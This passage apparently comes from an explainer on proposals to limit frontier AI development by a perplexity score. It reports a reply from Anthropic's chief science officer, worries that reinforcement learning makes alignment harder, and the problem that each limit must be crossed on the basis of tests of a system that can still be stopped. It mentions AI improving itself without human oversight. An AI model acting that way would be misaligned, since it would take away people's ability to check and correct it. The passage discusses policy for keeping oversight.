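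Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to work on shared measures, because he thinks developers must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. But he argued that the score misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could stop improving its pretraining and use its computing power for the later reinforcement learning stage, which can make a model much more capable without changing its score.

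That side effect could make alignment harder. A limit on perplexity alone would restrict text-prediction training, which worries Hubinger relatively little, and encourage the long reinforcement learning that worries him most. But Pachocki proposed combining perplexity with other measurements, so the disagreement is mainly about how much weight perplexity should get.

Agreed limits could make the jumps smaller and the intermediate stage longer, giving MacAskill's automated researchers more time. But they would not remove the first critical try. Developers would still have to decide that a system was safe enough to exceed the next limit, based on tests of a system that people could still stop.
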